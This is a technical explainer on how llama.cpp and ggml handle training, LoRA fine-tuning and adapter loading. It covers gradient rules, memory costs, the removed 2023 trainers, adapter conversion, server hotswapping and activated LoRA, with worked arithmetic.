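# Training, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters in llama.cpp and ggml

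## Why is training a model harder than running one?

llama.cpp is an open-source C/C++ program for running large language models on ordinary computers. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, and a recipe of arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Running a finished model in this way goes by the name of inference. Underneath llama.cpp sits ggml, a C library that represents the arithmetic as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and carries it out on the hardware at hand. Each kind of hardware has its own part of ggml, a backend: CUDA for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Metal for Apple's, Vulkan for GPUs of many makes, and so on. Models come as files in the project's own format, GGUF.

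ggml-org, which maintains both projects, has kept *llama.cpp* focused on inference. The main goal in its README is "LLM inference with minimal setup and state-of-the-art performance", and by August 2026 ggml-org had widened that only to include models that also take images. The ggml library has always had a slightly broader purpose. ggml-org lists automatic differentiation and two optimizers among its features, which are central to training but have no use in inference.

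Users wanted the trainer early. In March 2023, ekolawole (2023) asked for a program that would fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on new text, without a GPU (*How do we finetune the model with new data?*, issue 466 on the project's page). Green-Sky, a collaborator on the project, liked the idea but replied that it was "not on the short-term Roadmap". Another commenter objected that the repository was for inference only and that training on a CPU would take "literal months". A third thought a small amount of data would take hours. Neither offered a measurement. In May, Green-Sky reported in the thread that a contributor, xaedes, had written the backward operations that training needs (pull request 1360). Trainers followed, but ngxson (2024) deleted the first of them in *examples : remove `finetune` and `train-text-from-scratch`*.

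### One training step

The Ultra-Scale Playbook's *First Steps* describes training on one GPU as a loop of three stages: a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. The loss, a single number for how wrong the model was, is computed between the forward and backward passes.

The forward pass does the same arithmetic in training as in inference. During inference, the program can overwrite most of a layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, but during training it has to keep many of these intermediate results, called activations, until the backward pass.

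Training computes the loss by comparing the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in the training text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives about 1.39. Generating text requires a score for each vocabulary entry only at the newest position, but training requires these scores at every position. By the formula that Red Hat (2026) uses for ordinary full fine-tuning, the outputs alone would take about 5.6 GB in 32-bit numbers for a batch of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000.

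The backward pass then works out each trainable weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The header file of ggml-org's *GGML Tensor Library* has a toy example, f(x) = ax² + b. If x = 2, a = 3 and b = 4, the forward pass computes x² = 4, then ax² = 12, then f = 16. The backward pass starts from f, which changes at the same rate as ax². In turn, ax² changes three times as fast as x², and x² changes 2x = 4 times as fast as x. Multiplying these rates gives a gradient of 12, which matches the worked version of the example for ggml. The factor 4 depends on the value of x, so the program could not discard that value after the forward pass. In a language model, the same chain runs back through dozens of layers.

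According to Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, the backward pass through a linear layer takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A full training step therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model once over the same text. So the dispute in issue 466 over whether training would take months or hours was largely about the amount of text and the size of the model.

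Finally the optimizer changes the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g from each weight w:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

where η is the learning rate. AdamW, the common choice for language models, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

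$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

The hats mark a correction for the early steps, when both averages are still close to their starting value of zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages move, ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls weights gently towards zero. Dividing by the square root of v makes step sizes similar for weights with large and small gradients.

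Inference never writes to the weights, so llama.cpp maps the model file into memory as read-only data. Training has to write to them, so llama.cpp's current trainer, *finetune.cpp*, has to turn memory mapping off. It also forces the key-value cache, where the model keeps its attention data for earlier tokens, to use 32-bit numbers, because an operation in the backward pass lacks 16-bit support.

### A gradient rule for every operation

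ggml can only train a model if it has a backward rule for every operation between the loss and the trainable weights. Contributors have added these one at a time. A commit to ggml (pull request 14483) supplied the rule for one form of SwiGLU, a step that multiplies one input by a smoothly gated version of another. The rule has two parts, one for each input. If the backward pass meets one of the related operations that the commit did not cover, the program aborts.

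A rule is still only mathematics until somebody implements it for the hardware. JohannesGaessler (2025), in *CUDA* (pull request 11257), wrote backward passes for several operations on NVIDIA GPUs, and that work does nothing for an Apple laptop. The project's own table, llama.cpp's *GGML Operations*, had these entries in November 2025:

| Operation | Use in training | CPU | CUDA | Metal | Vulkan |
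|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS_ENTROPY_LOSS and its gradient | Loss | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OUT_PROD | Gradients of matrix multiplications | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| SOFT_MAX_BACK | Gradients through attention | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| RMS_NORM_BACK | Gradients through normalization | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OPT_STEP_ADAMW | Weight update | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table can lag behind the code. For example, it lists no backend for the SGD update, although the commit that added SGD to llama.cpp came with a test run on a GPU. But stale entries are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which matches the project's priorities. llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2025), issue 14909, invites contributors to fill the gaps in the table and notes that the backward operations belong to training, "which is WIP and does not require immediate attention".

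Errors in gradients are also harder to notice, because a slightly wrong gradient may only make a model learn badly, while a wrong forward operation tends to produce visible nonsense. The llama.cpp test suite can therefore optionally check gradients against finite differences. In the toy example, this means computing f at 2.001 and 1.999 and dividing the difference, 0.024, by 0.002, which gives 12, matching the gradient.

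### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes. Full fine-tuning, in which all the weights may change, needs 4 bytes per parameter for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for AdamW's two averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, the baseline in *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025), so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB, plus memory for activations. The weights alone take 28 GB in 32-bit form, or about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

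Plain SGD has no averages to store, so it needs only 8 bytes per parameter, or 56 GB for the same model, plus activations. Scott Logic (2023) used an optimizer without stored state to measure baseline resource use, but warned that the setup was "highly unrealistic" because commonly used optimizers take up a lot of memory.

Activation memory follows no such simple rule, because it grows with the length of the text and the number of sequences in a batch. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements* warns that for long sequences, activations and other temporary data can take as much memory as everything else combined. They can take more. The Transformers documentation describes a test with BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model with 1.3 GB of weights. Training it on four sequences of 512 tokens at a time filled 14.9 GB. Sixteen bytes per parameter accounts for a little over 5 GB of that,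 and the GPU's own code for another 1.3 GB. The remaining 8 GB or more is presumably mostly activations and temporary buffers. The standard remedy is gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes more time because the program keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

### LoRA

Most of those 16 bytes are there because every weight can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

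$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product is zero at first and training begins from the unmodified model. The pair of small matrices, one pair for each adapted layer, is a LoRA adapter.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 4, LoRA's matrices B and A together have 4 × (4096 + 4096) = 32,768, which is 512 times fewer. With AdamW in 32-bit precision, full fine-tuning of the matrix takes about 268 MB of memory. LoRA takes about 67 MB for the frozen matrix and about 0.5 MB for the adapter's weights, gradients and optimizer state.

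Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The model's weights alone take 350 GB, so they account for nearly all the remaining memory. Training speed improved less, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU. This is roughly what one should expect, because LoRA only avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights. Training still needs the full forward pass, and the backward pass still has to go through all the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

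Quality held up in their tests, where LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better on several models.

### Quantization and QLoRA

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, and it is the main reason that large models fit on small machines; llama.cpp has formats from 8 bits down to 1.5. A simple version cuts the weights into blocks, finds the largest magnitude in each block, scales the block so that this value lands on the largest available integer, and rounds everything. For 8 bits that gives

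$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127}{\max|x|}\,x\right)$$

and the program stores the scale next to the integers so that it can recover approximate weights later.

Rounded weights are hard to train directly because rounding can erase small updates. Suppose a 4-bit format has integers from −7 to 7 and the largest weight in a block is 0.35. The available values are then 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.10 is stored as the integer 2. If the optimizer adds 0.001, the new value of 0.101 rounds back to 2 and the update is lost. After 25 such updates, a 32-bit weight would reach 0.125, but the 4-bit weight would still be 0.10. Differentiating through the rounding doesn't help either, because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero.

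One solution is to keep a full-precision copy of the weights during training. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) covers methods that do this, such as L4Q, but these methods lose the memory savings from quantizing the weights. For full fine-tuning, Red Hat advises training without quantization and then quantizing the result.

LoRA offers another way to train a quantized model, because it never updates the base weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) froze the base model in 4-bit form and trained 16-bit adapters on top. In both the forward and backward passes, the program expands each base matrix to 16 bits for the multiplication and leaves the stored 4-bit version unchanged. Only the adapters receive weight gradients, so small updates are never rounded to 4 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB, with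 ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning, to under 48 GB.

Dettmers and colleagues broke down the memory used to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one sequence at a time. The 4-bit base took 5,048 MB and the adapters 26 MB. The gradients passing through the layers took 567 MB, or 18 MB per sequence with checkpointing. Because adapters use so little memory, there is little reason to limit their number, and the team matched full fine-tuning only when they put adapters on all the linear layers. The adapters' rank made no difference in their tests.

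Most fine-tuning of this sort happens in Python on NVIDIA GPUs, with PyTorch to compute the gradients, Hugging Face's PEFT library to manage the adapters, and packages such as Unsloth to make training faster and easier. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), for example, used PEFT. Unsloth can export its results to GGUF, so a user can train in Python and use llama.cpp only to run the model.

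## How did the first trainers work, and why were they removed?

One contributor, xaedes, wrote most of llama.cpp's early training code, starting with the backward operations of May 2023. Baby-llama was a toy program that trained a tiny model from random weights. In June, *train : improved training-from-scratch example* (xaedes, 2023, pull request 1652) added a version that could also generate text.

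The same pull request made the backward pass through softmax much cheaper. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and because each probability depends on every score, its derivative is a square matrix. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that matrix has about a billion entries, or 4.1 GB in 32-bit numbers, for a single position in the text. But training only needs the product of this matrix with the gradient g that arrives from the loss. If y is the list of probabilities, the product is

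$$y \odot \bigl(g - (y \cdot g)\bigr)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and y · g is a single number. xaedes gave ggml an operation that does this step without building the matrix.

### A Shakespeare model with 30 million parameters

Another program, train-text-from-scratch, could train a small model with the same architecture as Meta's Llama models on any text file. Its README has one example, a model of Shakespeare with 16 layers, a context of 64 tokens and a width of 256, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In *train-text-from-scratch and finetune nan loss on iter=2* (issue 3940), abb128 posted a log of the same command. The log includes the two sizes missing from the README, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 768 for the feed-forward part of each layer.

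Each layer has four attention matrices of 256 by 256, three feed-forward matrices of 256 by 768, and two normalization vectors:

$$4 \times 256^2 + 3 \times 256 \times 768 + 2 \times 256 = 852{,}480$$

The sixteen layers have 13,639,680 parameters in total. One table turns tokens into vectors and another turns vectors back into token scores, and each has 32,000 × 256 = 8,192,000 parameters. With a final normalization vector of 256, the model has 30,023,936 parameters, nearly 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. More than half of the model's parameters are in the two vocabulary tables.

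The memory figures in the log fit this count. Weights and gradients took 240 MB, or 8 bytes per parameter. The optimizer took 360 MB, or 12 bytes per parameter, although AdamW's two averages need only 8. The other 4 probably hold a running sum of gradients, used when several batches are combined into one update. The correct answers took another 131 MB, almost exactly the size of a table with 32,000 numbers for each of the 1,024 tokens in a batch, although one number per token would be enough to identify the answer. Intermediate results took 702 MB. In total, the program needed 1.4 GB to train a model with 120 MB of weights.

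The first loss was 10.3735, the natural logarithm of 32,000. A model has this loss when it gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability, as expected before training. Each iteration took about three seconds on six threads of an AMD server processor, and the program estimated 15 minutes for all 256 iterations.

### LoRA over a quantized model

At the 20 bytes per parameter in that log, a model with 3.43 billion parameters would need 69 GB, not counting intermediate results. In the thread that ekolawole started, PriNova had suggested that LoRA could make fine-tuning feasible on a CPU. Pull request 2632, *train : finetune LORA*, added xaedes's LoRA fine-tuning program, finetune, to llama.cpp in September 2023.

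According to its README, *finetune* used rank 4 by default and put adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices and both vocabulary tables. It also adapted the normalization vectors, at rank 1. For a 3.43-billion-parameter model, this gives about 6.8 million trainable numbers, or 0.2% of the total. In a user's log in *Segmentation Fault on GPU* (issue 7337), they required 55 MB of memory for the adapter and its gradients and 82 MB for the optimizer.

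The base model stayed in quantized form. For each adapted matrix, the program added the adapter's product to the base weights and held the sum in 32-bit numbers, which xaedes found gave better gradients:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad y = W'x$$

The scale α/r is 1 at the default settings. LoRA software more commonly computes Wx + B(Ax), which gives the same y without building a second full-size matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix takes about 8 MB at 4 bits per weight, while its corrected version takes 67 MB at 32 bits.

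The backward pass also became more expensive, because the gradients reach A and B by way of W′. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top G$$

and G has as many entries as W′. So finetune kept LoRA's large saving in optimizer memory, but it still had to do the arithmetic for a full set of weight gradients, which LoRA usually avoids.

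### Making it fit in memory

Some of the memory savings came a month before finetune. In August 2023, xaedes's pull request 2439, *Train mem usage and other improvements*, removed optimizer tensors that AdamW didn't need. This cut the optimizer's memory overhead from seven times the size of the model to twice its size. For 3 billion parameters in 32-bit form, the overhead fell from 84 GB to 24 GB. xaedes noted that the old code may have been slightly faster on small models.

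The August changes also brought gradient checkpointing. The usual rule is to keep about √n checkpoints for n layers, but xaedes worked out that this is best only if a checkpoint and a layer take the same amount of memory. Suppose the program keeps a checkpoints of size u, and has to recompute and hold b layers of size v between one checkpoint and the next, with ab = n. The memory needed is then

$$au + bv = au + \frac{nv}{a}$$

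Setting the derivative with respect to a, which is u − nv/a², to zero gives

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{nv}{u}}$$

If a checkpoint takes u bytes of memory and each of 36 layers takes 4u, the layers need 144u without checkpointing. The √n rule gives 6 checkpoints with 6 layers between them, which takes 6u + 24u = 30u. The corrected rule gives 12 checkpoints with 3 layers between them, which takes 12u + 12u = 24u.

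Each gradient needed its own place in memory from the start, because the program set every gradient to zero before each pass and then added contributions as they came in. Reused memory might have contained leftover numbers. xaedes changed the backward pass so that the first contribution replaces the zero instead of adding to it, which let gradients share memory with other temporary results.

The largest memory saving came from changing the order of computation. When an operation has two inputs, ggml normally computes the first before the second. xaedes had the program measure peak memory for both orders and choose the one that used less. For CodeLlama 34B, a code-writing model, with one sequence of 64 tokens, this cut memory from 92,928 MB to 4,628 MB, a factor of 20. These figures must leave out the base weights, which would take up about 17 GB even at 4 bits.

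The way finetune built its corrected matrices probably explains the size of the effect. In a multiplication of weights by activations, the weights are the first input. If the program starts with the weights, it builds W′ for a late layer and must hold it while computing all the earlier layers that the activations depend on, so corrected matrices accumulate in memory. If it starts with the activations, it can build each W′ just before using it.

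### Hours or months

*Finetune LoRA on CPU using llama.cpp*, an anonymous guide, gives the most detailed training times. The writer used an Intel i7-12700H laptop processor, 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce 3060 GPU with 6 GB of video memory. A short test ran 256 iterations on Shakespeare, with one sequence of 256 tokens at a time, rank 4 and an 8-bit OpenLLaMA base model. For a "realistic" run, the writer assumed 2,469 samples of up to 4,096 tokens, two passes over them and rank 16.

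| Model | Short test: time | Short test: memory | Realistic run: time | Realistic run: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2 h 49 min | 8.2 GB | 42 days | 19.5 GB |
| 7B | 7 h 53 min | 13.1 GB | 94 days | 32.8 GB |
| 13B | 15 h 1 min | 21.6 GB | 159 days | 57.5 GB |

The times are the program's own estimates, which the writer read at the second iteration, so nobody waited the full 159 days. They are rough, since in one comparison eight threads came out slightly slower than four, but an error of 10 or 20% would hardly matter here. The table includes times that fit both predictions in issue 466, where one commenter had expected months and another hours.

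The short test processes 65,536 tokens, so the 3B model trained at about 6.5 tokens per second. Hu and colleagues had reached 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with GPT-3, a model some 50 times larger. A run sized between the two columns could still be useful, though. The writer estimated that training needs about 1 MB of text to make a meaningful difference. That is roughly 250,000 tokens, which would take the 3B model about 11 hours at the speed of the short test.

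Shortening the sequences from 256 tokens per iteration to 16 only cut the time estimate for the 3B model to a third, or 55 minutes. Much of each iteration's time evidently went to work that didn't depend on sequence length, probably including rebuilding all the corrected matrices.

Checkpointing cut the 3B model's memory use from 20.3 GB to 8.2 GB, and training without it finished only about 11% sooner. Users could also save memory with gradient accumulation, in which the program runs several sequences one after another and adds up their gradients before it updates the weights. Running four sequences in turn instead of at once cut memory use from 14.4 GB to 8.2 GB but increased the time from 8 h 37 min to about 12 hours.

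The GPU made surprisingly little difference. Compiling llama.cpp with NVIDIA's matrix library cut the estimated training time from 3 h 37 min to 2 h 54 min for the 3B model and from 18 h 47 min to 14 h 51 min for the 13B model, a gain the writer put at 20 to 30%. It also used about 2 GB more memory. Most of the work stayed on the CPU, where adding threads soon helped much less. Four threads were 3.3 times as fast as one, but eighteen were only 1.4 times as fast as four.

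Those figures make Morgan's slow training run, described in *best practices for using llama-train-text-from-scratch* (discussion 8654), less surprising. Morgan was training a model from scratch on 44 MB of English text, using a 60-core computer. After more than a few weeks, the log showed sample 1,142,529 of 11,276,953, about 10%, and Morgan expected the rest to take until the following year.

That percentage understates how much of the text the model had been trained on. In abb128's log, 27,584 tokens of Shakespeare gave 27,520 samples, so a new sample starts at every token and neighbouring samples overlap almost completely. The trainer seems to have split Morgan's file the same way, with about one sample for every four characters. If the samples were 64 tokens long, as in the README, a tenth of them would have covered each token about six times. The loss was 2.43, which corresponds to a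 typical probability of about 9% for the correct token.

Morgan wrote in December 2024 that a run on the Shakespeare text had taken about a month and given "somewhat useful results". The run must have been much longer than the README's 256 iterations, or used a bigger model. Morgan had more than 3 billion words by then, but had not managed to train anything on them.

### Bugs and upkeep

finetune supported only Llama-type models. It built its own version of the model's computation graph instead of using the graph that llama.cpp ran for inference, so a new type of model could work for inference without becoming trainable. MotorCityCobra, in *LoRA fine tuning on quantized models is the future* (discussion 5131), wanted to add Mistral 7B, a popular model from the French company Mistral AI. MotorCityCobra knew PyTorch but could make nothing of the ggml code, and asked where to begin. Nobody replied.

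The program sometimes accepted models that it could not handle. In *Finetune produces unusable LoRA for Mistral model* (issue 3852), maxxk trained adapters for Mistral and its derivative Zephyr, with base models in three quantizations. After a single iteration, a prompt about building a website produced fragments such as "PAM,IT A) MER W W 0". The same procedure worked for TinyLlama. One iteration should barely change a model, so the cause looks like a bug rather than poor training data.

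In abb128's case, the loss was normal at the first iteration and undefined from the second. Training is useless from that point because every later update is calculated from undefined values. abb128 saw the problem on two machines and in both trainers, then tested older versions and found that both trainers had worked until one particular commit.

GPU support was also patchy. In November 2023, *finetune* (pull request 3762; Godfrey, 2023) added an option to place some or all of the model's layers on a GPU. Godfrey's first attempt, following the README, ended in a failed assertion, a check that stops the program when something is wrong. Base models in 16-bit form also didn't work until Godfrey wrote the missing additions for CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. In May 2024, the user in issue 7337 still got a long row of dashes and then a crash after putting all the layers of a 3B model on an NVIDIA T4G.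 The person who tried to help said they didn't know much about "the training logic". In June, CodeBobobo reported another failed assertion (issue 7877), apparently while fine-tuning a Llama 3 model.

Meanwhile, ggml kept changing, and the trainers needed repairs. Georgi Gerganov, who started both ggml and llama.cpp, had to fix the trainers' memory calculations and gradient storage when llama.cpp took in a new version of ggml in November 2023 (pull request 3912). In January 2024, Uzo Nweke fixed a memory bug in finetune by changing llama.cpp, and labelled the change a temporary workaround (pull request 5033). A month later, Gerganov updated both trainers again because llama.cpp had adopted a rewritten memory allocator (pull request 5452).

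### The removal

In July 2024, *Refactor lora adapter support* (pull request 8332) gave llama.cpp new code for loading adapters. Later that month, ngxson proposed deleting finetune and train-text-from-scratch (pull request 8669). The maintainer slaren approved the deletion on 24 July. Gerganov approved it on 25 July, and ngxson merged it that day. llama.cpp kept the *export-lora* tool, which had shipped with finetune and merges adapters into a model.

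ngxson gave no reason in the commit message. The bugs, the repeated repairs and the new adapter code all came before the removal, but their order does not show which of them, if any, decided the matter.

People kept looking for the program, and JLouisBiz asked on Hugging Face where to find it because it was not in llama.cpp's repository (*Where do I find llama-finetune?*). By then JohannesGaessler had been working on a successor. JohannesGaessler's plan for ggml, *Refactor GPT-2 examples and add training support* (issue 1025), was to reuse the function that builds llama.cpp's inference graph, so that the trainer would not need a separate copy of each model. llama.cpp did not have a fine-tuning program again until 2025.

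## How does llama.cpp load, swap and merge LoRA adapters?

llama.cpp could use LoRA adapters before it could train them. In March 2023, skeskinen (2023), in *Support for Loading a Subset of Tensors for LoRA Models*, asked for a way to load only the tensors that an adapter affects. Users could already merge an adapter in Python, with a script from the alpaca-lora project, and convert the result, but this gave them another complete model file for every adapter. Contributors added direct loading in April (pull request 820).

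### Adding the adapter to the weights

The `--lora` option made the program multiply each pair of adapter matrices and add the product to the base weights in memory. After that, the adapter required no extra work per token.

As in training, the program couldn't change weights that were memory-mapped as read-only, so `--lora` turned mapping off. Mapping lets the operating system load parts of a file on demand and share one copy between programs. Without it, the program had to read the whole model into its own memory. In mid-2023, *Support using mmap when applying LoRA* (pull request 2095) introduced a private, writable mapping, in which the operating system copies a piece of the file when the program first writes to it. The project soon reverted the change because it hurt performance for users who locked the model in memory.

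Rounding could erase an adapter's changes to a quantized model, just as it can erase small training updates, because the changed weights had to be converted back to the low-bit format. If the format's values are 0.05 apart, an original weight of 0.12 is stored as 0.10. Adding the adapter's 0.02 gives 0.12, which rounds back to 0.10.

The option `--lora-base` reduced this loss by letting the user supply a second, higher-quality copy of the model, typically in 16-bit form. The program used this copy's values for the weights that the adapter would change. In the example, it would start from 0.12, add 0.02 and round 0.14 to 0.15. The second file was about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters.

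Only the first of several adapters could use the higher-quality copy, since the others had to build on weights the first had already changed. To replace an adapter, a program had to reload the model, because otherwise the new adapter would be applied on top of the old one.

### Keeping the adapter separate

The July 2024 rewrite, *Refactor lora adapter support* (pull request 8332), leaves the base weights alone and adds the adapters' contribution to the result of each matrix multiplication:

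$$y = Wx + \sum_i s_i\,B_i(A_i x), \qquad s_i = c_i\,\frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}$$

The user sets c with `--lora-scaled`, while `--lora` sets it to 1. The constants α and r come from the adapter. Multiplying A by x first keeps the extra work small, because the result has only r numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter adds 131,072 multiplications per token to the base matrix's 16,777,216, or less than 1%. Computing BA first would take 268 million multiplications.

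Most adapters are trained in Python, so the rewrite included a converter, `convert_lora_to_gguf.py`. It reads an adapter in PEFT's format and the base model's directory, then writes a GGUF file. The converter needs the base model's architecture because llama.cpp splits or reorders some weight matrices when it converts a model, and the adapter's matrices must be changed to match.

Fortunately, the converter can usually rearrange B and A without multiplying them. InternLM2, for example, keeps the query, key and value matrices of its attention layers in one large matrix, which llama.cpp splits into three. Each row of BA depends on only one row of B, so the converter can split B and give all three parts the same A:

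$$\begin{pmatrix}B_q\\B_k\\B_v\end{pmatrix}A=\begin{pmatrix}B_qA\\B_kA\\B_vA\end{pmatrix}$$

If a model needs a rearrangement that the converter cannot apply to the two factors, the conversion stops with an error.

At startup, llama.cpp loads the adapter's matrices beside the model and attaches them to a context, which is one running session of the model. It can later detach them or change their scale without changing the model's weights, so memory mapping can stay on. Quantized base models also work better, because the program no longer rounds the adapter's correction to the base model's format. The `--lora-base` option no longer had a purpose, and llama.cpp briefly accepted but ignored it before *examples : Fix `llama-export-lora` example* (pull request 8607) removed it later in July.

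On a GPU, llama.cpp loads the adapter into the GPU's memory. Adapter matrices can be very narrow, so the rewrite also had to keep matrices with too few columns out of one of the CUDA multiplication routines.

The rewrite also added support for mixture-of-experts models. These have several feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter for such a layer has a separate A and B for each expert, and llama.cpp picks the pairs for the chosen experts.

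Adapter files in the 2023 format, which the finetune program wrote, stopped working. That format lacked the labels that the new one uses to mark a file as a LoRA adapter and name the model architecture.

### Two faults in loading and conversion

Putting adapters in the same kind of memory as the base weights caused a crash in 2025. In issue 12587, amakropoulos reported that llama-server, the project's web server, crashed while loading an adapter for a 4-bit, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a CPU. The crash happened in code that rearranges quantized weights so that the CPU can multiply them faster. The loader had put part of the adapter in the memory reserved for these rearranged weights, and the code probably could not rearrange an unquantized adapter matrix. amakropoulos traced the crash to one commit and found that reverting it fixed the problem.

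The other fault made adapter files larger than necessary. The original converter wrote 16-bit files by default and could also write 8-bit ones, but pull request 8980 accidentally made all adapters 32-bit. *Allow Quantizing LoRA Again* (2025), pull request 17453, restored the choice in November 2025 but kept 32 bits as the default, as does a later copy of the converter, *convert lora to gguf*.

The difference can matter for large adapters. A rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has about 40 million parameters. It takes 160 MB at 32 bits per parameter and 80 MB at 16.

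### Swapping adapters in the server

Switching adapters no longer requires a reload, because the base weights stay unchanged. Pull request 8857, *server : add lora hotswap endpoint (WIP)*, added this to llama-server on 6 August 2024. The user must still name every adapter file at startup by repeating `--lora`. With `--lora-init-without-apply`, the server loads the adapters but leaves them off. Hugging Face's *Introducing GGUF-my-LoRA* has an example with four adapters, but its sample command starts llama-cli, the command-line program, instead of the server.

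A GET request to the address `/lora-adapters` returns each adapter's number, file path and current scale. A POST request to the same address changes the scales:

```json
[
  {"id": 0, "scale": 0.2},
  {"id": 1, "scale": 0.8}
]
```

The server sets any adapter missing from this list to 0, which turns it off.

To see what these scales do, take a very small layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose base matrix leaves its input unchanged. Both adapters have rank 1, adapter 0 has α = 1 and adapter 1 has α = 2:

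$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_0=(1\;\;1),\;B_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=(1\;\,{-1}),\;B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

For adapter 0, A₀x = 3, so its contribution before scaling is (3, 0). For adapter 1, A₁x = −1, which gives (0, −1). The full scales are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the output is

$$y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}+0.2\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}+1.6\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

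The scales don't have to add up to 1. An adapter's influence relative to the others depends on its α, rank and trained matrices as well as its scale.

At first, a POST request changed the adapters for all users of the server. Around the start of 2025, *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request* (pull request 10994) added a `lora` field to individual requests, with the same list of numbers and scales. Requests with different adapter settings cannot share a batch, so a busy server loses some of the time it normally saves by processing tokens from several requests together.

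A later bug made adapters slower even when nobody switched them. The server set the adapters again for every batch, and each time llama.cpp also replanned the computation's memory. Pull request 19280, *only reset LoRa configs when they have changed from previous batch* (2026), proposed remembering the previous settings. Build b8049 of llama.cpp included a fix and a revised programming interface for adapters.

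### Switching without losing the cached prompt

Swapping the adapter is quick, but the model may then have to process the whole prompt again. The key-value cache contains two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention layer. The model computes a key by multiplying the token's internal representation h by a weight matrix:

$$k=W_K h$$

An adapter on this matrix changes the key. Adapters in earlier layers also change h, so even a layer without an adapter can need new keys and values. If the server kept the old cache, the adapted model would use keys and values computed with different weights.

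This takes a lot of computation when an adapter has only a small task at the end of a long conversation, such as estimating how certain the last answer is. *aLoRA Support* (gabe-l-hart, 2025, pull request 15327) added a type of adapter for such cases, called activated LoRA or aLoRA. It switches on only when a particular sequence of tokens appears. The unmodified base model processes everything before that sequence, so the server can reuse the cache for that part. The adapter has to be trained to work this way, since ordinary adapters are trained to be active for the whole prompt.

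The converter saves the trigger sequence in the adapter's GGUF file. When a request uses the adapter, llama-server searches the prompt backwards for the trigger. If the trigger is missing, the server turns the adapter off. Otherwise it reuses cached tokens only up to the one before the trigger. It runs any uncached tokens in that earlier part through the model with the adapter's scale set to 0, then turns the adapter on for the rest.

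An early version placed the boundary one token off, so its results depended on whether the server had already run the same prompt without the adapter.

gabe-l-hart compared the two kinds of adapter on IBM's Granite 3.2 model with 8 billion parameters. The base model answered a question, and then each adapter estimated the certainty of the answer from a prompt of 95 tokens. With aLoRA, the server processed 6 prompt tokens in 79 ms. With ordinary LoRA, it processed all 95 in 193 ms. The time fell much less than the number of tokens because small batches are less efficient, and gabe-l-hart warned that the timings of such a short test meant little. On a long prompt the difference should be much larger. At the ordinary adapter's rate of about 2 ms per token, 10,000 tokens would take 20 seconds.

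The adapters themselves worked less well. In another test, the context was "My name is Gabe" and "I work for IBM". An adapter that predicts whether a question is answerable classified "What company does Gabe work for?" as answerable but "Where does Gabe work?" as unanswerable. gabe-l-hart attributed this to the particular adapters, which were still under development, and that seems fair because the server had applied them at the right place. The server also allows only one activated adapter per request, and gabe-l-hart still wanted to test whether simultaneous requests for the same adapter could interfere with each other.

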